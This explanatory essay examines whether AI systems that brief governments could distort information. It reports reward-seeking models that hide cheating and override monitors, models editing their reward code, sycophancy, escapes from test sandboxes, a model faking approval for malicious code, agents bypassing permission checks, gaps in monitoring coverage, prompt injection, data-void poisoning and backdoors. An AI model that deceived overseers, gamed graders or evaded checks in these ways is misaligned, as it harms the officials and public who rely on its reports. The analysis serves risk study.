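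An attacker had to plan the Natanz deception in detail, so it isn't evidence that an AI would develop one by itself. An experiment that CNAS cites shows how a false display can arise without a plan. Researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm had no concept of deceiving anyone, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Training had rewarded whatever looked right to the people watching, and blocking their view was easier than picking up the object.

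### The missing intercepts of 1964

The last case involved no faulty or hostile machine. On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. On the night of 4 August, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported that they were under attack again and fired for hours at radar and sonar contacts. NSA historian Robert Hanyok later reviewed the agency's intercepts of North Vietnamese communications and concluded that there had been no second attack. North Vietnam's navy had spent the night trying to salvage boats damaged on the 2nd.

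Within hours, officials in Washington had reason to doubt the reports. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, cabled that many of the contacts now looked doubtful. He suggested that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain them, and advised a full evaluation before any further action. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and the military chiefs then looked for confirmation. They gave the most weight to intercepted communications in which the North Vietnamese seemed to describe the battle themselves.

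Those intercepts had come through the NSA, and Hanyok found that the agency's reports to the Pentagon and the White House left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts. The missing ones pointed away from an attack. Read together, he wrote, they showed that the North Vietnamese were not even sure where the destroyers were. The items the NSA did pass on contained analytic errors, unexplained changes in translation and, as described earlier, two unrelated messages joined into one. That merged message was among the strongest pieces of evidence for the attack.

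President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliatory air strikes on television late that evening. Three days later, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution with only two votes against it in the Senate, and Johnson used it as legal authority for the war in Vietnam. Doubts about the incident had reached Washington within hours, and senators were openly questioning it by 1968. The NSA did not release Hanyok's study, which contained evidence supporting those doubts, until 2005, 41 years after the incident.

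McNamara did what a careful reader should. He received a doubtful report, asked for confirmation and got it from what seemed to be a separate and better source. He couldn't tell that someone had already removed most of its contents. Like the minister with 12 accurate citations, he could check every intercept in front of him without learning anything about the ones that were missing.

Hanyok thought the selection was deliberate, but he found no order from the White House and no evidence that people at every level had colluded. In his account, NSA staff, apparently a few mid-level people, left out contrary intercepts to support the Navy's claim that an attack had happened. He could not establish exactly how or why they made those choices.

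A complete set of intercepts might not have kept the United States out of the war. Johnson's government was already considering stronger action against North Vietnam, and another incident might have served the same purpose. Mistranslations also contributed to the wrong picture, along with selective reporting. The omitted intercepts survived in the NSA's files, and Hanyok could find them because he had clearance to read everything the agency had collected and time to compare it with what the agency had sent.

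## Would an AI system distort information for its own ends?

The NSA staff who left out contrary intercepts in 1964 apparently wanted to support the Navy's account. An AI intermediary could leave out reports without any motive, because its training rewarded pages that people approved of, or it could do so to serve aims its developers never gave it. Researchers have found plenty of evidence of distortion caused by training rewards. Distortion that serves an AI's own aims is much harder to look for, and the fullest public estimate of its likelihood comes from Anthropic, which is assessing its own models.

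### Reports that look right

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how developers could train a system to report what it knows when nobody can check. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each action it might take, and its owners choose the action whose prediction looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI has to account for the picture, so it must in some sense know that the diamond is gone, even though the owners still see a diamond in the predicted video.

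An obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The trainers can reward it only when they think they know the answer. A reporter that passes on the AI's own information would do well, but so would one that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, and differ only when someone has fooled the camera, which is when the owners most need the reporter.

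Training may favour a system that reports what its graders believe over one that reports the truth. Suppose developers train a briefing system on 1,000 past outages, and their graders got the cause wrong in 30 of them. A system that always reports the true cause would agree with the graders 970 times, while one that correctly predicts their opinion and reports it would agree all 1,000 times and earn a higher score. More careful graders would narrow the gap, but it would remain as long as they made mistakes that the system could predict.

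Christiano and his co-authors looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and found a possible way for each of their proposals to fail. They did not show that real systems learn to fail in these ways. Experiments make the worry more concrete, because the model that became more convincing without becoming more accurate and the robotic arm that blocked the camera both learned to produce what looked good to the people judging them.

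Anthropic described a more recent example in August 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, researchers turned an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 into a system that seeks reward. When a task involved a score or a grader, this version was more likely to do whatever would raise its result, including things it had not practised in training. When researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor.

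The model also behaved well when the grader would reward it for doing so. On a set of impossible programming tasks, it cheated much less when the researchers presented the tasks as a test for cheating, and it often explained that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Presenting the tasks this way made little difference to the model before this training. In settings with nothing resembling a grader, it still seemed well behaved. An official who tested a similar briefing system with a few obvious trick questions would probably conclude that it was honest.

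The researchers made this model deliberately, so it shows what training can produce but not how often ordinary training produces it. Such a model would also slant a page towards whatever the people scoring its pages liked, rather than towards any goal of its own concerning blackouts or ministers.

### Telling leaders what they want to hear

People tend to like agreement, and sycophancy is the best-documented result of training models on their approval. A study led by Stanford doctoral student Myra Cheng, published in *Science* in March 2026, tested 11 leading AI systems and found all of them sycophantic to some degree, according to Fortune (2026). The researchers gave the models nearly 12,000 prompts about social situations, some of them from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the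 models still sided with the writer 51% of the time, Fortune reports.

In experiments with more than 2,400 people, a single conversation with an approving AI made participants more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. According to the Miami Herald, they also rated the flattering systems as more trustworthy and helpful, and were more willing to use them again. A company that removes the flattery may therefore lose customers. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some versions of its GPT-4o model were "overly flattering or agreeable".

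Siding with someone in a quarrel between friends is different from misreporting an event in a situation report, but leaders ask for judgements as well as facts. In an example from an article carried by ArcaMax, a general asks whether an infantry division is ready for combat. The answer depends on which of many true reports about fuel, training and broken vehicles the AI system treats as important. TechTarget warns that a chief executive's chatbot can take the executive's initial preference, supply arguments for it and return it as a polished recommendation. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives said they regularly used AI to support their decisions.

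The minister in the blackout example might ask on the way into the meeting, "It's hackers again, isn't it?" Even during a technical fault, a few dozen reports look like signs of an attack, and a system inclined to agree could fill the page with them. If the minister had instead complained about the supplier's software all year, the system could use the same archive to support that view.

A model can also find a leader's opinions unusually easily, because they appear in speeches and interviews, and some official guidance tells staff to put the reader's name in the prompt. The *Science* study covered only brief exchanges. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model. A minister who has used the same assistant for two years could therefore face more sycophancy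 than the study's participants did.

Human aides flatter ministers too, so an AI would make matters worse only if it were more sycophantic than they are. Sycophancy is at least fairly easy to test for, because its direction depends on the reader. If two ministers had opposite hunches, a sycophantic system would slant their briefings in opposite directions, and an official could see the difference by comparing them. A system with its own aim would be more likely to slant both briefings the same way, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

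### Aims that nobody gave it

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether flattery could develop into something more serious by training models on a series of tasks that rewarded gaming the test, beginning with flattery. In a small share of later trials, the models edited the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the project, discusses it in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them and, like the reward-seeking Opus, they are evidence about what could happen.

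A model might distort a briefing because it has a consistent hidden goal. Such a model would pursue that goal across many conversations and could wait for a good opportunity. Another model might have no lasting plan and behave badly only in unusual circumstances, such as after a strange combination of instructions. Anthropic calls the first kind coherent misalignment and the second context-dependent misalignment, and most of its reassurance about governments concerns the first kind.

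A model might also have a motive to play down events that reflect badly on AI. Suppose the control software installed at the six substations contained an AI model, perhaps the same one that drafts the minister's briefing. If the maintenance note reached the minister, the government might restrict such software or stop using the briefing system. A model that cared about how widely people used it would have a reason to rank the note lower, and doing so would take only a small change.

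Tests have found only slight evidence of this motive. Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* describes tests of a Claude Opus variant trained to refuse fewer requests, which the company uses mainly for safety research. The variant showed a mild increase in self-serving bias, for example when recommending AI systems to users, and this led to "somewhat misleading statements". Measures of self-preservation and deception also rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent models. In separate tests, Claude models tended to be more positive about Anthropic and its leaders than about rival developers.

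Preferring one's maker in a product recommendation is very different from hiding the cause of a blackout, and a supplier's human employees would have a stronger motive to hide it. Still, a slant is hardest to see under these conditions, because a small bias affects only the close calls. Researchers could test for it by giving a system the same 4,000 reports twice, changing only whether the note says "new control software" or "new AI control software". If the note ranked lower whenever it mentioned AI, they would have found that the system was acting on such a motive.

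### Anthropic's estimate

Decision sabotage first appeared in Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) on its Claude Opus 4 model, as the last of nine routes to catastrophe. According to the update log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company later committed to writing a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research. The February 2026 Risk Report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, lists eight routes, the last of which is "decision sabotage within major governments".

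Under Anthropic's definition, a model must have the opportunity to significantly shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. It must then use that opportunity to influence government actions in ways that increase its own power to act or serve its other peculiar interests. The sycophantic page about hackers would not count, however much damage it did, because the model would gain nothing from it. Anthropic believes that governments account for most of the risk outside AI companies' own use of the models.

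Anthropic rates each route by how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the whole effort would be. It gives decision sabotage "high frequency" and "moderate complexity". To influence important decisions, a model would have to choose carefully what to show decision-makers and their advisers over many conversations, without making the pattern obvious. Copying itself to an outside server would take only a few suspicious actions at first, but they would be very difficult, so Anthropic rates that route as low in frequency and high in complexity.

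It is reassuring if a model would need to slant many pages to achieve its ends, because each one is another chance to get caught. Suppose each slanted page has a 2% chance of making someone suspicious enough to investigate. A model that needs 100 such pages has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of avoiding an investigation, while a model that needs only one has a 98% chance.

A crisis could therefore weaken the argument. Changing a government's policy on AI might take hundreds of slanted briefings over a year, but the order to cut the remote links depends on a single page, so Anthropic's frequency rating fits a slow campaign for influence much better than an emergency. On the other hand, a model would have to misbehave on that particular evening, and it may have less to gain in an emergency. It is not obvious what it would gain from the order, though the most plausible gain is that officials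 would rely on the system more during an attack.

Anthropic then lists three factors that reduce the risk and rates the strength of each. It rates the first, a lack of any consistent tendency to misbehave, as strong. Its tests found no coherent hidden goals in Opus 4.6, and it expects none to appear in government work. The company considers this "largely sufficient to rule out risk", because a model that misbehaved only occasionally could not keep up a campaign across many settings.

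The evidence that this holds in government offices is thinner than the rating suggests. Anthropic based the rating on "a few very lightweight assessments" within an automated test, and concedes that its limited view of government use makes realistic testing harder. It raises that problem mainly about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model, but an unrealistic test could miss a slant of any origin. A government briefing system has long-term goals, repeated interactions and conflicting instructions, and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that some behaviours appear only over time, when a model has any of these.

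The second factor, which Anthropic rates as moderate, is that governments use its models in more limited ways than Anthropic itself does. Anthropic says that governments, especially legislatures, are slow to adopt new technology, and that AI models do not have a public reputation for being highly reliable.

Monitoring is the third, and Anthropic rates it as weak. The company can see much less of what its models do for outside customers than for its own staff. It still thinks the customer would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards catastrophe, either in the model's written reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". Watching for such recommendations would catch a model that proposed something bizarre, but not one that left information out or proposed something that looked reasonable, such as cutting the remote links during a suspected cyberattack.

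These ratings mean that the case rests mostly on the models not being inclined to mislead governments. If they were so inclined, the case would rest on one moderate factor and one weak one. Anthropic judged the risk for the sabotage category as a whole to be "very low but not negligible".

### The version that governments use

Some government customers use Claude Gov instead of the model this assessment focuses on. Claude Gov is a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic has trained slightly further to refuse fewer requests in classified work. The difference matters because, according to Anthropic, a model's alignment is very sensitive to the details of such training.

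Anthropic ran its automated audit on Claude Gov, using another AI model to simulate users and situations and look for bad behaviour. Anthropic found little or no change on measures of deception and sabotage. Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some for which Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. Anthropic considers this more relevant to people misusing the model than to the model acting on its own. It saw no reason for specific concern about sabotage.

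Claude Gov was also less likely than the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 to mention that it might be in a test. Anthropic expects that this is because Claude Gov refuses fewer requests. Models often bring up testing while refusing, so a model that refuses less will mention tests less, even if it recognises just as many. The drop in mentions would make Claude Gov's good behaviour more convincing only if it meant that the model recognised fewer tests, so the result gives little information about whether it would behave the same way in a ministry.

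The tests are evidence against a large change, since a version that had become generally deceptive would probably have shown some sign of it. But because of technical limits, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler set-up than in its main assessments. It also tested only behaviour and relied on earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 for evidence about the model's internal states. This kind of audit is better at detecting lies than at detecting a page that leaves out a maintenance note, because omissions are hard to test for in any setting.

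### Does a major government already rely on it?

Anthropic's analysis lists the claims its conclusion depends on and the evidence that would cast doubt on each. One claim is that no major government relies heavily on a Claude model in a way that would let the model strongly influence high-stakes decisions. That claim would be in doubt if there were credible signs that "any LLM-based system" had such a role in a major government where Claude is deployed. An LLM is a large language model, so the system could come from another company.

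That wording makes much of the known government use of AI relevant. The Pentagon counts about half a million regular users of generative AI, the CIA has issued an AI-generated intelligence report, and a president reportedly spent hours asking Grok about a country before ordering the capture of its leader. The Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude itself during the opening strikes on Iran, which began in the month named in the Risk Report's title.

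Whether the claim has failed depends on how one reads the word "heavily". Most Pentagon use seems to be paperwork, and nobody has publicly established how much Grok influenced the president or what Claude contributed to the strikes. On a strict reading, none of this proves that a language model heavily influences high-stakes decisions. But it is credible evidence of the kind Anthropic said would cast doubt on its argument, and more has appeared since February.

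Governments also use Claude for work that Anthropic never approved. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the Chinese government used Claude to analyse social media posts, judge how politically sensitive they were and pick possible targets for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. In June, Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build a commercial platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The cases in Anthropic's threat intelligence report (2026) run from December 2025 to August 2026.

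In the Chinese case, the model acted as an AI intermediary by selecting which people officials would look at. Nothing suggests that it slanted the selection for its own purposes, and the officials using it were probably far from the top of the government. The case is mainly relevant to Anthropic's moderate factor, since a government that lets a model choose whom to question is not adopting it cautiously. It also shows that Anthropic can detect some unauthorised use, though the company cannot know how much it has missed.

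The American government hasn't been especially cautious either. In February 2026, after months of negotiation, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued in a statement that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons. In its Risk Report that month, the company counted on governments to limit their own use of models with a reputation for unreliability. The Pentagon was meanwhile objecting to Anthropic's limits, though it could reject a supplier's rules and still be careful in practice.

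The label should reduce the military's reliance on Claude. It would reduce the underlying risk less if the Pentagon replaced Claude with another company's model, which might have no comparable public assessment.

### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". It corrected "low" to "very low" in a model's system card, the document that describes the model's tests, to match the rest of the text. On 14 August it published a Risk Report that raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

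The rise applies to misalignment in high-stakes settings generally, and the reported reasons for it are unrelated to government briefings. The eighth route is still on the list, now called undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic also argues that customers use its models less, and more conservatively, than its own staff do.

One incident behind the change involved the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of the document, describes how the institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July. The institute had removed the models' normal safeguards and given them internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

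In the most serious case, the model tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. It hid the code inside a bug fix, submitted the fix to the software's maintainers, and used a second account to make it look as if someone else had approved the change. The model was trying to influence a human reviewer's decision by controlling what the reviewer saw. Most of what the reviewer would have read was true, since the bug fix was real.

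However, the model was pursuing the challenge it had been set, and nothing in the account suggests it had an aim of its own. Researchers had also removed its usual protections. The episode is much stronger evidence that current models can devise such a deception, and will use it to complete a task, than that they would mislead a minister for their own benefit. But a briefing system whose task is to "keep the department's response on schedule" could also mislead a minister without having an aim of its own.

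Anthropic had disclosed another set of incidents in July. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that the models had broken out of a test environment meant to be isolated and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Mowshowitz points out that the company had run the evaluation 141,006 times with unintended access to the open internet, and found the problem only in a large review prompted by similar events at OpenAI. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether it could now confirm that there were no other incidents.

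Anthropic says its arguments probably still support "very low" and describes the higher rating as a precaution. Those arguments depend heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the company concedes that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He largely accepts the claim about covert capabilities for now, but thinks the overall rating should be at least "low" and perhaps "medium". He also doubts that misalignment is much less dangerous when it appears only in certain contexts, because one such context could be when a model is confident that nobody is testing it.

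METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined parts of Anthropic's reasoning. It reviewed the pilot report in 2025 and then two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy for the later review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but identified some places where further analysis would improve the report.

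METR was more critical of another part of the February Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR wrote in its review of that section (2026) that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. This verdict doesn't apply to decision sabotage, but it shows that an outside reader with access to private material can reject an argument the company finds convincing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports since April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

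### How much the lack of a known case is worth

No AI model is publicly known to have slanted a government's information for its own ends without someone instructing it to. How reassuring this is depends on how likely a real case would be to become public.

There are good reasons to think an AI system would distort information for its own ends, but it may struggle to hide this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had trouble being subtle, and in its 2024 experiment only the model that pushed hardest changed people's decisions. Current models also do much of their planning in written reasoning that people and other models can read. Because millions of people use these systems, a model with a persistent hidden goal would have to avoid revealing it in nearly every conversation.

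However, newer models may be subtler than Opus 4.6. In the UK institute's July test, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and faked an approval for it. Anthropic also has trouble seeing everything its models do, even internally. According to the security specialist's summary of its automated monitoring, coverage is best for programming agents. The more thorough monitor reads 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, for example to run a program or search the web, and the specialist notes that all the incidents behind the higher rating occurred in this traffic. It reads 0.02% of the remaining internal traffic, or one exchange in 5,000, and not consistently.

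Anthropic concentrates its monitoring on tool use because a model that only writes text cannot delete a file or attack a server. Mowshowitz objects that a model can still plan, or try to persuade its user, without tools. Decision sabotage needs only text, so it would mostly occur in the traffic Anthropic checks least. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

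In another case from the August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs. Nobody was monitoring these agents, and Anthropic learned about them only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because it has no record. If a briefing system left out the maintenance note, there would be no such visible sign. Even if someone found the note a year later, they couldn't tell from the omission whether the system had misjudged the note or hidden it.

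A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the chance of detection matters. Suppose an official initially thinks there is a 10% chance that some model in government use has distorted information for its own ends. If a real case would become public 90% of the time, hearing of none should reduce the official's estimate to about 1%. If a real case would become public only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

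The first figure is probably closer to the truth for blatant and repeated distortion, and the lack of a known case is good evidence that today's models don't do this. The second is closer for a single omission in a classified briefing, because Anthropic cannot see those briefings and the officials who can see them usually don't see what the system left out.

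## Does relying on AI for detection and response give attackers a new target?

Yes, because anyone who can influence the AI system that informs officials about an emergency can influence their response, even if the model has no aims of its own. An attacker who wanted the minister to cut the remote links could manipulate the AI instead of breaking into the grid operator's network or bribing an aide. Some of these attacks require only an email account or a website, while others require a position inside the company that trains the model.

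### Instructions hidden in what the AI reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot always tell them apart. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding an instruction in a document, email or web page, which the AI then obeys as if it came from its user. One of the 4,000 reports about the blackout could look like an ordinary customer complaint but contain a line telling the briefing system to ignore anything about software. A clerk who noticed the line would find it suspicious, but the AI might obey it, and the minister would see only the finished briefing.

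The attacker only has to put text where the system will read it. This is easy with a public inbox or the open web, but much harder with a classified network, where the text would have to come from an insider or a file that officials brought in from outside.

People already embed instructions for AI systems in web pages. Site owners, contributors and attackers can all do so, as Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Google researchers searched a public archive of websites for known patterns of prompt injection, then used the company's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers found pranks (such as an instruction to tweet like a bird), attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for AI visitors and some malicious attacks.

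Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the archive holds 2 to 3 billion pages a month, but that the researchers left out social media. A search for known patterns would also miss new ones, and a web archive doesn't contain the emails and attachments that make up much of a situation report. Two security companies, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks, have published their own cases, the latter in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. Both sell protection against such attacks, but Google's findings are consistent with theirs.

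A shop that gets an AI to rank its products higher uses much the same technique as an attacker who gets a false warning ranked higher, and shops have a steady reason to improve it. Most of what Google found seems trivial next to a blackout, and no prompt injection is publicly known to have changed a government's crisis briefing.

### Planted material in data voids

An attacker can also influence an AI without giving it instructions, just by publishing pages that fill a data void. A data void is a subject with so little reliable material that planted material dominates search results. If an aide asks about the supplier's new software and the attacker wrote the only pages that mention it, even a well-behaved AI will probably summarise those pages.

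*AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, says that breaking news can also be a data void. It describes a test from a Chinese state television investigation, in which researchers used a commercial tool to flood the web with fake reviews and rankings of the Apollo-9, a fitness tracker that did not exist. Within hours, chatbots were recommending it, and some still did a day after the investigators exposed the fraud. Such tools cost between about $520 and $4,765 for three months.

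An attacker who intends to cause the blackout can publish the misleading pages months earlier, which gives them time to spread. Pages published only after the blackout began might spread too slowly to affect a minister who must decide within two hours.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat planted material. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reported a much lower figure. The study tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked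 claims. It found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (2025).

The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. In an earlier audit with a similar result (31.75%), NewsGuard asked about each story in three ways, according to an article carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the story was true, and one came from a "malign actor" who openly wanted disinformation. A hypothetical chatbot that repeated a false story 5% of the time when asked neutrally, 15% when asked a leading question and 80% when asked to write propaganda would score 33% overall, but 5% in a test with only neutral questions. An aide looking for facts would normally ask a neutral question, so NewsGuard's average may overstate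 the risk to that aide.

The two groups also tested different chatbots, at different times and on different subjects. An appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), shows that one question taken from NewsGuard, about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no references to Pravda sites. When the UTS commentator tried the same claim, ChatGPT and Copilot called it false and linked to fact-checkers. A well-known false story may stop fooling chatbots because fact-checkers fill the gap in coverage, in which case any test that reuses old stories would understate the risk.

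Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation reflected gaps in the available information more than deliberate manipulation. They called their audit preliminary and narrow and acknowledged that someone could create such gaps on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that surface Russian state media, also discusses these gaps, known as data voids, as a target for hostile states.

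The 5% figure is good evidence that Russian websites had not broadly captured the chatbots of 2025, but much weaker evidence about how chatbots would perform in an emergency. If errors cluster where reliable sources are scarce, the error rate in the first hours of a blackout could be far above the average for all questions. A summary can also hide where a claim began. Lawfare describes how false stories saturate fringe outlets and spread into the wider web, where AI systems pick them up and reinforce them. By then the minister's page might cite several non-Russian outlets for a claim that began in Russia.

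### Poisoned training and hidden loyalties

Planted pages do lasting damage if a developer collects them as training data. A model trained on them may repeat their false claim after the pages have disappeared, and an official who wants to check it may find no source. An attacker can attempt this by publishing large amounts of material and hoping a developer uses it. Someone who can edit the training data directly has a much better chance of succeeding.

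There is good evidence that Russia has tried to manipulate AI systems. According to The Cipher Brief, Bloomberg reviewed 73 leaked documents in June 2026 from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm. The documents describe "Project 2026", a network of fake think tanks, media outlets and sites resembling Wikipedia, meant to influence the information AI systems later draw on about the war in Ukraine. The real Wikipedia may offer another route, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found contributors steadily citing Pravda sites there.

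It is much less clear whether these efforts have changed any model. DFRLab also found Pravda material in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but the chatbots may have found it by searching the web rather than learned it in training. This matters because a ministry can block a website from its search tool in minutes, but it cannot remove a claim from a model that another company trained.

A backdoor requires more access and gives the attacker more control. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a name or a subject, appears in its input, so ordinary tests may never reveal the backdoor. A hidden loyalty makes the model favour the interests of whoever planted it, perhaps only when the stakes are high. An attacker would usually need to train or alter the model to plant either one. The developer could do this, as could a rogue employee, a contractor who adapts the model for government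 work, or a state that can compel any of them.

States already influence some models openly. According to an opinion piece from CEPA, a Washington think tank, Estonia's intelligence service considers the Chinese model DeepSeek effectively a propaganda outlet that suppresses facts. Users can discover this kind of slant by asking about subjects that the Chinese government censors. A loyalty that appeared only in briefings about a blockade or a cyberattack would be much harder to find, and none is publicly known to have turned up in a government's AI system.

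*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares a trusted AI to Kim Philby, the senior British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. Philby rose to head the section of MI6 that worked against Soviet intelligence, so besides stealing secrets he could influence how Britain understood its main adversary. Graves is mostly concerned with models that misbehave without anyone having planted the behavior, but the comparison fits a model with a deliberately planted loyalty even better, because Philby was working for someone else.

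### True posts and a false conclusion

Even if a briefing system rejected every falsehood an attacker planted, the attacker could still mislead it with true statements. In November 2026, Hu, He and colleagues showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that an attacker can lead models to accept rumours using only statements consistent with the record.

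Researchers took 1,090 rumours from Twitter discussions of six events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. For each rumour, AI agents selected true reports, wrote them up as short posts and arranged the posts to suggest the rumour without stating it. Another model then read the posts, reported its own conclusions and judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

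In the *Charlie Hebdo* example, the posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model inferred that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another example, posts about hostages in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, which the model treated as the number of hostages.

Checking each fact would not have prevented these mistakes. Hu and colleagues illustrate why with a set of posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers. A reader may conclude that the airport has closed, but a fact-checker would find each post accurate, because that claim isn't in any of them. To catch the unsupported conclusion, someone has to ask whether the posts would look any different if the airport were open but badly delayed.

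Adding more AI reviewers helped little. When five models read the same posts and voted, the majority still accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the model group. Another model that saw the posts and the five models' reports accepted 58% to 70%. The reviewers had no more evidence than the first reader, so their agreement added nothing. In a smaller test, asking two models to reason step by step made them more likely to accept the rumours.

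These rates probably overstate what an attacker could achieve against a ministry. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so a model that accepted one had drawn an unjustified conclusion but not necessarily a wrong one. Many of the models were small, and none was among the strongest available by late 2026. The attacker had also written everything the model read. When the researchers inserted the most influential post from a misleading set into ordinary reporting, it did not consistently strengthen belief in the rumour. An attacker who could add only a few messages to the 4,000 about the blackout would therefore have a harder task, unless the briefing system selected those messages and little else.

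Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns a model when a set of posts promotes a conclusion that no single post establishes. It raised an alarm for 91% of the misleading sets and 4% of ordinary reporting about the same events. But when the researchers arranged posts around true claims, the monitor found direct support in only 39% of the sets, so it would probably also warn about many true conclusions. The real cause of the blackout is one such conclusion, because no single report says that the new software opened the breakers. An official could work it out only by combining the maintenance note with the list of substations.

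### Responders' understanding as a target

All of these attacks use the AI to influence the people who read its output. Dykstra (2026), a researcher at the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies, argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that security specialists should treat defenders' understanding of their systems as part of the attack surface. The paper starts from the premise that nobody fully understands a large computer system. Attackers have always exploited the gap between what a system does and what its defenders think it does. That gap becomes easier to exploit when defenders rely on AI-written summaries and explanations to understand events.

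Dykstra divides the attacks into four kinds, which exploit how an AI interprets its instructions, the evidence it produces or relies on, the authority people have given it, or the understanding of the people who supervise it. These can reinforce each other. Suppose a grid operator has told an AI to send fewer alerts to the control room. An attacker could make an intrusion's alerts resemble the routine ones that the AI has learned to suppress, and begin the intrusion when the staff are already overloaded. The staff would miss the attack even though the AI followed its instructions and every security control worked as designed.

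The attackers at Natanz had to falsify the sensor readings. If the operators had relied on an AI summary instead, the attackers might have left the readings alone and influenced only how the AI described them.

Organisations have always depended on colleagues whose thinking nobody can inspect, but Dykstra argues that relying on an AI is different because institutions have had centuries to build safeguards around people. A colleague who signs a report can be questioned and punished, works at a speed that reviewers can match, and often says "I don't know". Nobody is responsible for an AI's approval unless someone has assigned that responsibility, and its prose sounds about equally confident whether or not it has good grounds. An outsider usually has to deceive a colleague directly to manipulate them, but anyone who can affect an AI's inputs may be able to steer it.

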